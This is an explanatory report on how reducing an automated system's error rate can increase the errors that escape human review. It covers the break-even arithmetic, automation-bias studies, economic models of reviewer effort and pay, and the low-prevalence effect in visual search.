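# When higher accuracy in automated systems fails to reduce risk: residual errors and human verification

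## How errors get past a human check

Many organisations that automate part of their work have a person check the output. A lawyer reads a contract summary drafted by software before it goes out, and a doctor edits a language model's draft reply to a patient before sending it. The person finds most of the system's mistakes, and making the system more accurate often leaves fewer mistakes to do harm. It can fail to do so when people find a much smaller share of the mistakes than they did before the system improved. Researchers have studied versions of this problem since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits and more recently in offices and clinics.

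### Counting what escapes

Take a firm whose system drafts 100,000 documents a year. A reviewer reads each draft, corrects what is wrong and releases it. The *error rate*, p, is the share of drafts that are wrong before anyone checks them, and accuracy is 1 − p. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. The rest is the *miss rate*, m = 1 − d. An error that passes review and takes effect is an *escaped error*, and the *escaped loss* is what the firm should expect such errors to cost. With N for the number of outputs and c for the average cost of one escaped error:

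expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × c

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, also uses the product p × (1 − d), but with different letters. In that paper, the miss rate depends on how many minutes the worker spends checking.

Suppose the firm's first system gets 5% of 100,000 documents wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They miss 500 of the 5,000. The firm then buys a better system that gets only 1% wrong, but reviewers catch only 40% of the *residual errors*, the ones the improved system still makes. They miss 600 of the 1,000. The firm now releases 100 more wrong documents than before, even though the new system makes one-fifth as many errors.

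The firm could not detect this from its own records. Its log of corrections shrinks from 4,500 entries to 400, which looks like progress, but a system with an error rate of 0.4% and perfect reviewers would produce the same 400.

The formula does not require d to fall when p falls, but d is not fixed for a given reviewer and can change even when the system does not. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs against company filings, and in one condition told it that the drafter's error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. The misinformed reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment isolates the change in d because p stayed constant, but the reviewers were models working under explicit costs, so the size of the effect is weak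 evidence about people.

### The break-even rule

Lowering the error rate from p₀ to p₁ reduces escaped errors only if p₁ × m₁ is smaller than p₀ × m₀, where m₀ and m₁ are the old and new miss rates. In other words, the miss rate must grow by less than a factor of p₀/p₁. The firm cut its error rate by a factor of five, so its miss rate had to stay below 50%, five times the old 10%. Reviewers therefore had to catch more than half of the errors, but they caught only 40%.

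| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors before review | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 40% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rule also limits how often the problem can arise, because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. If the firm's reviewers had been catching only 75% of errors, 1,250 would have escaped under the old system, and fewer would escape under the new one even if nobody checked its output. So an accuracy gain can increase the number of escaped errors only where the original check was good. Once a system's raw error rate drops below the old escape rate, here 0.5%, fewer errors will escape than before however inattentive the reviewers are, as long as the volume of work stays the same.

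The comparison also depends on how many documents the firm drafts and how much harm each error does. If each remaining error does twice as much harm as an old one did, the firm needs a catch rate above 75% to keep its expected harm from rising. The same is true if the firm responds to the better system by drafting twice as many documents.

Factory inspection has long used the same arithmetic. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a plan in which inspectors draw 52 items from each lot. They accept the lot if they find three or fewer defective items; otherwise they inspect the whole lot and replace every defective item. When 12% of incoming items are defective, almost nine lots in ten fail the sample and get the full inspection, so only 1.38% of outgoing items are defective. When the supplier improves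 to 6%, about 62% of lots pass on the sample alone, and the outgoing defect rate rises to 3.72%. The share of incoming defects that get past inspection increases more than fivefold.

The inspectors in that plan follow a fixed procedure under which better lots get less scrutiny, so boredom and too much trust in the supplier play no part. The outgoing defect rate is highest when the incoming rate is intermediate, and it falls again as lots improve further. At 1% incoming defects, nearly every lot passes, but no more than about 1% of what goes out can be bad.

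### More escapes, higher costs, or worse than the machine alone

People who warn that better automation can be worse may mean that more errors escape than before, that the whole workflow costs more once checking is included, or that the person and the machine together do worse than the machine alone. Popular accounts seldom make clear which is meant. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, writes that mostly correct systems "can still degrade decision quality", but does not specify whether the comparison is with a less accurate system, no system, or the same system left unchecked.

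A firm can let more errors through and still lower its total cost. Suppose it reviews 100,000 documents and each escaped error costs $500. Under the old system, review cost $2 per document and 500 errors escaped, so the total was $200,000 for review plus $250,000 in losses. Under the new system, reviewers read faster, so review costs $0.50 per document, but 600 errors escape. The total is now $50,000 plus $300,000, which is $100,000 less. If each escaped error cost more than $1,500, the new system would be more expensive, because losses from the 100 extra errors would exceed the $150,000 saved on review.

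Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and measures it in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The paper also gives an example of how easily completion time can mislead. Two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to produce by hand. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief, and somebody else may have to spend time fixing them later.

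Reviewers can also catch every error but lose time doing so. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted replies could make doctors spend longer editing a message than they would have spent writing it themselves.

How much checking a workflow needs depends on more than accuracy. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document workflows typical of daily work at financial firms and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors within 1%. A plain tool was 96.2% accurate, but all of its output needed review because nothing in it indicated where the errors might be. Tools that had to cite sources and state their confidence were slightly less accurate, at 94.8%, yet a reviewer could skip about half of their output, and errors stayed within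 the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in what they read. That assumption is in doubt, so the true burden is probably higher.

Some of the human work does not shrink as accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, separates the work of judging an output from the work of responding to it once someone has accepted it. Better accuracy can reduce the work of judging, but the work of responding grows with the number of accepted outputs, whether they are right or wrong.

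In the example, the new system would release 1,000 wrong documents without review and releases 600 with it, so the check is much weaker than before but still helps. This assumes that reviewers leave correct documents alone. A reviewer who acts on a *false alarm*, a correct output flagged as wrong, turns a good document into a bad one. Review makes the result worse than the machine's alone only when reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they repair wrong ones. Under the old system, the firm's reviewers could have spoiled one correct document in 21 before reaching that point. Under the new one, they repair 400 documents and could spoil any of 99,000 correct ones, so the limit is about one in 250.

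Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general form of this condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of an AI system (simulated in some studies), and then made a final decision. The catch rate alone does not show whether the clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy. In a study of knee scans, the AI was wrong 306 times and the final decision was right in 203 of those cases, a catch rate of 66%. But the radiologists also ended up wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases the AI got right, so joint accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the AI alone. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, the doctors caught only 42% of the AI's errors but ended up wrong in only about 5% of the cases it got right, so joint accuracy was 80%, against 73% for the AI alone.

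In four of the seven studies, clinicians working with the AI performed worse than the AI alone. These were also the four in which the AI was more accurate than unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI suppresses human correction. Their data cannot establish this, because the studies differ in task, specialty and many other ways. Another possible explanation is that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person is wrong in most disagreements, so someone who overrides a strong AI with the same care as a weaker one will do more damage.

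Larger collections of experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis that separated experiments by whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. These averages cover many kinds of collaboration besides checking, and the underlying studies vary widely, but they make it unsafe to assume that adding a reviewer to a strong system improves the result.

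### Bainbridge's irony and automation bias

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, describes plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to watch. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to make sure it was working properly. Bainbridge thought this close to hopeless. The computer weighs more variables, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the original task, it is a poor basis for this check. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

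The paper argues from plant experience and other people's studies, and does not test what happens as accuracy rises. Its most pessimistic point applies less to documents than to chemical plants, because a reviewer with a contract summary can stop and open the contract.

Later researchers named this monitoring failure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system.

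In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events when an automated aid stays silent and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In a simulated flight task, 80 students each had 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an aid that prompted them. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their instruments were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, of which the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18. It gave a wrong instruction on six others, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Despite these errors, the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided group.

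Expertise only partly protects people from accepting a system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency.

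Automation bias explains why a catch rate can be low, but for an accuracy gain to backfire, the catch rate has to fall as the system improves. It might do so for three main reasons. Reviewers put less effort into checking when they find fewer errors. People miss rare things more often than common ones. And improvements tend to remove the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to recognise. Reviewers have some choice about effort, but the other two factors can lower the catch rate even when reviewers try as hard as ever.

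## How much checking is worth doing as errors become rarer

Checking a document helps only if the document contains an error, so as a system makes fewer errors, an hour of checking prevents less harm on average. A reviewer who weighs that benefit against the time it takes will therefore check less as the system improves, even if they are never bored, lazy or too trusting. Several economic models describe this choice. In these models, whether an accuracy gain lets more errors escape depends on how quickly checking finds errors, who bears the harm from missed errors, and whether the reviewer knows how accurate the system is.

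### Choosing how long to check

Let L be the loss from one escaped error and e the *verification effort* spent on one document, measured here in minutes. From now on, c is the cost of one minute of checking, not the cost of an escaped error as in the earlier formula. The reviewer chooses e to make the expected cost per document as small as possible:

c × e + p × L × (1 − d(e))

The first part is the cost of checking and the second is the escaped loss. The catch rate is now a function of effort, d(e). *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a common choice, which in this report's notation is d(e) = 1 − exp(−k × e). This fits a reviewer who searches at random and finds the same share of the remaining errors every minute. If k is 0.5, one minute catches 39% of the errors, and a second minute catches 39% of the rest.

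One more minute costs c. It reduces the escaped loss at a rate of k × p × L × exp(−k × e). The reviewer should stop when these are equal, which happens when

p × L × exp(−k × e) = c / k

The escaped loss equals c/k, which does not depend on the error rate p. It therefore stays the same however accurate the system becomes, as long as the reviewer still checks at all. If the error rate halves, the reviewer reduces checking until the miss rate has doubled.

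Suppose an escaped error costs $1,000, a minute of checking costs $1, and k is 0.5. Escaped errors then cost an average of $2 per document, which corresponds to two wrong documents in every thousand.

| Error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Escaped loss per document | Total cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 96% | $2.00 | $8.44 |
| 2% | 4.6 | 90% | $2.00 | $6.61 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 80% | $2.00 | $5.22 |
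| 0.5% | 1.8 | 60% | $2.00 | $3.83 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Between the first row and the fifth, the system's errors become 25 times rarer, but exactly the same number get through. The whole benefit is saved time, which cuts total cost by three-quarters. A client who cares only about receiving a correct document gains nothing. Checking stops when p falls to c/(k × L), here 0.2%, and further accuracy gains reduce the number of wrong documents only after that point.

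### When more errors escape

For a small improvement, the break-even rule becomes a statement about percentages. If p falls by 1%, escaped errors fall only if the miss rate rises by less than about 1%. The *elasticity* of the miss rate with respect to the error rate, ε, is the percentage change in m for each 1% change in p. It is negative here, because the miss rate rises as errors become rarer. The rate at which escaped errors change with p is

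m × (1 + ε)

If the elasticity ε is between −1 and 0, this is positive, so fewer errors escape as p falls. If ε is below −1, more errors escape as accuracy improves.

The escaped loss in the table stays constant because the random searcher has an elasticity of exactly −1. A slightly different catch-rate curve would make it rise or fall. Let h be the rate at which further checking finds the errors still left. At the effort the reviewer chooses, the escaped loss equals c/h, and random search keeps h constant. If the reviewer instead works through the document line by line and never rereads a line, each minute covers the same amount of text and so finds a growing share of the remaining errors. A reviewer who shortens this kind of check stops while h is still low, so the escaped loss rises. If most errors are obvious on a first skim and the rest take very long to find, a shorter check stops while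 h is still high, and the escaped loss falls.

The next table gives illustrative escaped losses per document for three reviewers. Each catches 96% of errors when the error rate is 5%, then adjusts their effort to minimize their own total cost.

| Error rate | Quick skim, then slow progress | Random search | Line by line, riskiest passages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2% | $1.26 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
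| 1% | $0.89 | $2.00 | $10.00 |

The skimmer's catch rate is 1 − 1/(1 + a × e), where a measures how quickly checking finds errors, and the escaped loss falls in proportion to the square root of p. Huang and colleagues use this form in their main example as an approximation to the random-search curve because it is easier to work with. The difference between the two doesn't matter for their purposes, but it changes the answer here. The line-by-line reviewer's catch rate is 1 − (1 − e)², where e is the share of the document read and a full reading costs $20. This reviewer reads 80% of each document when the error rate is 5%, half at 2%, and none at 1%. As p falls from 5% to 1%, the escaped loss grows in inverse proportion to p.

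The same gain in accuracy can more than halve the loss from errors that reviewers miss, or multiply it by five. A firm cannot tell which to expect without measuring how the share of errors its reviewers catch depends on the time they spend checking.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, derive a similar condition for a different situation. In their model, the AI works with a fixed probability, and a person decides how much effort to put in before finding out whether its help is any good. Making the AI more capable on the occasions when it works can reduce output if the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate, because the person then cuts back by more than the AI adds. Output always rises if those returns diminish at a slowing rate. For one family of production functions, Aouad and colleagues show that the accelerating case corresponds to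 an increasing hazard rate, the same property that makes the line-by-line reviewer's escaped loss rise.

### A check that cannot be shortened

Some checks are all or nothing, such as a pharmacist phoning the doctor to confirm a dose. Suppose such a check costs $8 and catches 80% of errors, and an escaped error again costs $1,000. If p is the probability of an error, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × p × $1,000, so it is worth doing only while p is above 1%.

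At an error rate of 1%, checking leaves an escaped loss of $2 per case. Just below 1%, the reviewer stops checking and the escaped loss jumps to almost $10, as much as when the error rate was 5% and the reviewer checked everything. The escaped loss returns to $2 only when the error rate falls to 0.2%. A firm that replaces a system that has a 1.1% error rate with one that has a 0.9% error rate will therefore let through about four times as many errors.

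Total cost does not jump, however. At a 1% error rate, checking costs $8 and leaves $2 of escaped loss, while not checking costs nothing and leaves $10, so the total is $10 either way.

A reviewer who does all the checking, bears all the losses from errors, and knows the error rate cannot be worse off with a more accurate system. They could check exactly as before, with the same effort, and fewer errors would escape. If they check less instead, it is because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the additional errors they miss. A rise in escaped errors therefore doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake, and reviewers who insist on the old catch rate may be wasting their time. In these models, higher accuracy does real damage only if someone other than the reviewer bears part of the loss or the reviewer is wrong about the system.

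Aouad and colleagues' model contains a similar drop. In one example, a person can complete a task worth 1 alone, with effort that offsets 0.2 of that value. The AI either completes the task or contributes nothing, and the person must decide whether to do the work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. If the AI is at most 80% reliable, the person does the work and the task always gets done. At 81%, they leave it to the AI, and the task gets done 81% of the time. Only a perfectly reliable AI would bring completion back to 100%. As with the pharmacist's check, the person is no worse off for having stopped, because the saved effort makes up for the failures, but a customer who needed the task done may be worse off.

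### When the reviewer bears only part of the loss

An employee who lets an error through may get a reprimand while the client loses money. Suppose the reviewer doing the $8 check bears only a quarter of the $1,000 loss. The check then saves the reviewer an expected 0.8 × p × $250, so they stop checking once p falls below 4%. For the firm and its clients together, the check is worth doing until p falls below 1%.

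| Error rate | Does the reviewer check? | Cost of checking | Escaped loss | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | $8 | $10 | $18 |
| 3% | No | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| 3% | Yes, if required to | $8 | $6 | $14 |
| 1.8% | No | $0 | $18 | $18 |

When the system's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the total cost rises from $18 to $30 per case. The reviewer's own cost falls from $10.50 to $7.50, so they have no reason to complain about the new system. If nobody makes them check, the error rate has to fall below 1.8% before the total cost is lower than with the old system.

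Bearing only part of the loss does not produce this result by itself. If the random-search reviewer from the first table bore a quarter of the loss, they would also check too little, and the escaped loss would be $8 per document instead of $2. That loss would stay at $8 as the system improved, though, and total cost would still fall, from $11.67 at an error rate of 5% to $10.64 at 3%. Such a reviewer makes every system perform worse than it should, but the accuracy gain does additional harm only if it makes the reviewer cut back sharply.

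Huang and colleagues show how a sharp change can happen when workers also choose whether to use the AI. In their model, a worker can do a task alone, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The employer has more at stake than the worker. In their main numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses the worker 6 and the employer 12.

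A fast worker, whose effort on a task reduces the payoff by only 1, cannot spot the AI's errors. Working alone gives this worker an expected payoff of 3.5, compared with 3.1 for passing on the AI's output, so the worker does the task. If the AI's accuracy improves to 70%, the expected payoff from passing on its output rises to 3.8. The worker switches, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%. The employer's expected payoff, which also counts a small part of the worker's effort, falls from 7.2 to 6.2, and returns to 7.2 only when the AI reaches about 74% accuracy. The improvement therefore does harm only when the AI is accurate enough for the worker to prefer passing on its output but still less accurate than the worker.

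The switch is complete because, in the model, the worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. Huang and colleagues prove that this happens for any catch-rate curve with diminishing returns and any checking cost that rises at an increasing rate. When they add a cost that grows with reliance on the AI, workers delegate only some tasks and the change is more gradual, but quality can still fall. Once a worker has delegated, checking shrinks smoothly to zero as it becomes less worthwhile. If a check has a fixed cost, like the $8 one, checking stops all at once instead.

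Huang and colleagues show how to apply their model to real data using one clinician's records from the Collab-CXR dataset. They count a case as correct only if the clinician agrees with experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The results fit the pattern of a person trading some accuracy for time, but 38 cases from one clinician are too few to be conclusive. Huang and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the theory.

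### When the reviewer overestimates the system

A reviewer who is wrong about the error rate chooses the effort that suits the rate they believe. In the random-search model, the escaped loss is then c/k times the ratio of the true error rate to the believed one. A reviewer who thinks errors are a fifth as common as they are therefore lets through five times the loss that they would if they knew the true rate. Lijo's misinformed AI reviewer was in this position.

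Such a mistake can make an improvement harmful even to a reviewer who bears the whole loss. Suppose the error rate of the system in the first table falls from 5% to 2%, but the reviewer thinks it has fallen to 0.4%. They spend 1.4 minutes on each document and catch half of the errors. The escaped loss is $10 and the total cost is $11.39, up from $8.44 under the old system. If they had known the true rate, the total would have fallen to $6.61.

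Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model how a worker's beliefs about an AI's ability affect output. The worker has a fixed number of hours and tries to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes some time to set up. The AI attempts it, and the worker then chooses how long to spend reviewing and correcting the result. Less time on review leaves more time for other projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI never reduces the number of successes. If the worker overestimates the AI by more than a certain factor, successes fall over some range as the AI improves, and can drop below what the worker would have achieved alone.

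In an illustrative case of the model, a worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review corrects a failed attempt 63% of the time. With an AI that contributes nothing, the worker's best plan is to spend about 1.15 hours on each project after setting it up, which gives 47 projects and 32 successes. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the best plan is to skip review, which gives 100 projects and 50 successes. But if the AI succeeds only 21% of the time and the worker believes it succeeds half the time, they will still skip review, and only 21 of the 100 projects will succeed, about a third fewer successes than with the AI that contributes nothing.

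Underestimating the AI has milder effects. The worker spends too long on each project, which shrinks the gains from a better AI but does not turn them into losses. Underestimation can even help the employer. In the model, the firm pays for every use of the AI and the worker does not, so the firm would like the worker to take on fewer projects and spend more time on each, as an overly sceptical worker does.

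The reassuring result for a worker with correct beliefs depends on the assumption that a failed project does no harm beyond the missing reward. In the example, failures rise from 15 to 50 when the worker adopts the AI that is right half the time. That increase matters a great deal if a failure is a wrong prescription, though not if it is an unsuccessful sales pitch. If the harm from each failure exceeds about half the value of a success, the better AI leaves people worse off overall, even though the worker judged its accuracy perfectly and got more done.

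Qi and Wang give several reasons why experience may not correct people's beliefs about how well an AI performs. Its performance varies from task to task, so experience with one task is a poor guide to another, and new versions can arrive before anyone has learned how good the old ones were. People also tend to find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. Employers can add to the problem by judging staff on how much they use AI tools, as Qi and Wang report some organisations do. In document review, the number of corrections is not a reliable measure of the AI's accuracy, because it falls when people check less as well as when the AI makes fewer errors.

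### Paying someone to check

A firm whose reviewers have too little at stake could pay them for accuracy, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the system improves. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, when errors are rare, reviewers have to put effort into checking output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them doing so rises sharply. A rational firm might then delay buying the better tool, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests that oversight costs less when a tool is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, because people know where to look.

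The idea that a firm might deliberately choose worse technology dates back to at least 2020. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a paper from that year by Susan Athey and colleagues, in which workers put less effort into finding things out when an AI often makes the decision for them. If that effort is valuable enough, the organisation may do best to leave the decision with a person or limit investment in the AI's reliability, even though the AI predicts better. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives examples such as drivers who become lazy about checking their mirrors and personnel managers who look less hard for outstanding candidates.

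Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn the argument about pay into two theorems. In their model, the AI gets a share p of tasks wrong. A worker who puts in effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, corrects an error with probability q(e), and the effort costs them c(e). The firm cannot see the effort, only whether the final output is right. If it pays a reward R for each correct output, the worker's expected payoff is

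R × (1 − p × (1 − q(e))) − c(e)

Effort affects the outcome only when the AI has made an error. Otherwise, the worker earns R by passing on the AI's output. Extra effort therefore raises the worker's expected reward by R × p × q′(e) per unit, where q′(e) is the resulting gain in the probability of correcting an error. The worker stops adding effort when this reward no longer covers the extra cost.

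Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with a worker who catches an AI error with probability q(e) = e, where e is the worker's effort, at a personal cost of c(e) = e²/2. If the AI errs with probability p and the firm pays R per correct output, the worker chooses e = R × p. To get the worker to catch half of the AI's errors, the firm has to offer a reward of 5 per correct output when p is 10%, and 50 when p is 1%, although the effort costs the worker only 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all of the money pays for outputs the AI had already got right. Since the more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to catch, the firm's cost per error caught rises even faster than the reward, from 95 to 9,950.

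Their first theorem shows that this holds beyond the example. If workers are indifferent to risk and pay is a linear function of how many outputs are correct, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least some constant divided by p. Checking only a random sample of the outputs and paying for the correct ones does not avoid this. The second theorem covers any rule that pays more for more correct outputs, including bonuses for overall accuracy and schemes that compare workers. The required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for a worker indifferent to risk, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the first minimum by ten but only doubles the second.

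The second theorem's proof requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, so a firm that knows the error rate p could avoid the result by choosing a rule for that rate. If p is 1%, for example, the firm could pay nothing for individual documents and a bonus of 82 for every error-free batch of 100. In the example with q(e) = e, this gets the worker to catch half of the errors for an expected 0.5 per document instead of 50. If p is 10%, a bonus of about 8 for every error-free batch of 10 does the same for about the same pay. But the firm would have to check the worker's work to find out whether all 100 documents were correct, and the worker would lose the bonus on about four batches in ten despite doing what the firm wanted. Workers who dislike risk would want more pay to accept this.

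Both theorems assume that pay cannot be negative, which excludes fines. If the firm could fine the worker 50 for each wrong output, then at an error rate of 1% it would get the same effort for a flat fee of 0.375 per document, and would recover an average of 0.25 of that in fines. Few employers can fine their staff like this, but professionals who can be sued or lose a licence face a similar penalty. The paradox therefore probably applies less to a surgeon or an auditor than to someone labelling images for a few cents each.

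The problem disappears if the firm can observe checking directly. Huang and colleagues consider rewarding workers for verification effort, whether or not they find anything. In their numerical example, even a small reward leads more workers to check what they delegate and narrows the range of workers for whom the AI lowers quality. Such a reward requires a reliable measure of effort, and the time a document is open on screen is a poor measure. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying workers to catch them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on p.

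### How closely real reviewers fit the models

These models assume that people care only about their own pay, time and losses, but many real reviewers also care about doing the job properly. A nurse who checks every dose with the same care, whatever the machine's record, keeps catching the same share of errors as they become rarer, so halving the machine's errors also halves the number that escape. The models describe the pressure on such reviewers to check less, but not necessarily how they respond to it.

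There is some evidence that people adjust their effort in line with the models. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They still made too little use of the predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The drop in effort was a response to the AI's confidence in individual cases, so it does not show how reviewers react when a whole system becomes more accurate.

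The models mostly assume that the reviewer knows p. Qi and Wang relax this assumption, as do Huang and colleagues in an extension, where workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much and quality falls for more workers. But it is unclear which way people usually err. The students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid, and in the random-search model, someone who overestimates how common errors are will check too much and let through fewer errors than expected. Telling reviewers the true error rate could therefore reduce checking.

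The models also assume that a given amount of effort catches the same share of errors whether errors are common or rare. In the first table, a reviewer who spends 3.2 minutes on a document catches 80% of errors when the error rate is 1%, and would catch 80% in the same time if the rate were 5%. If people are worse at noticing errors they seldom encounter, k falls as the system improves. The escaped loss, c/k, would then rise with every accuracy gain as long as the reviewer kept checking.

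## Why people miss errors that seldom occur

Psychology experiments suggest that people are worse at noticing things they seldom encounter. When people search pictures for a target, they miss a larger share of targets if targets are rare than if they are common. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of examined cases that contain the target. For someone checking a system's output, the target is an error, so prevalence is the error rate p, and every gain in accuracy lowers it.

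### How much the miss rate rises

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the low prevalence effect in 2005, using a simulated airport baggage screening task in which volunteers looked for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount these results in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

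This fourfold rise in the miss rate is large, but it is far less than the break-even rule requires for more targets to get through, because targets also became 50 times rarer. In 10,000 images, the volunteers would have missed 350 tools at the higher prevalence and 30 at the lower one.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists on the same set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a setting where it was common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% when cancer was common, according to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

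The miss rate can be much higher when a target is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game who searched for 78 illegal items, some far rarer than others. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If these averages held for one item that appeared 1% of the time and another that appeared 0.15% of the time, players would miss the rarer one more times in total, because the miss rate rises ninefold while the frequency falls less than sevenfold. Most items in the two groups probably differed more in frequency than that, so the averages don't show whether players missed more of the rarer items in total.

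The game resembles document review in that a reviewer also looks for many kinds of error at once, such as a wrong figure, a missing clause or an invented citation. Each kind is rarer than errors as a whole. A system that gets 1% of documents wrong might invent a citation in one in several thousand documents.

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Under a rule like this, the miss rate grows by the largest proportion for good checkers. Suppose each halving adds ten points to the miss rate. When the system makes half as many errors, a reviewer who used to miss 5% of them misses 15%, and the number of escaped errors rises by half. For a reviewer whose miss rate goes from 50% to 60%, the number falls by 40%.

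### Seeing an error and calling it one

In *signal detection theory*, a checker might miss an error because their sensitivity is low or because their criterion is high. As they read a document, they find evidence that it is wrong. Wrong documents give more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but the two overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct passages look odd. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and distinct from the catch rate d, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how much evidence the checker requires before calling something an error. A checker who raises the criterion will have fewer false alarms and more misses, even if their sensitivity has not changed.

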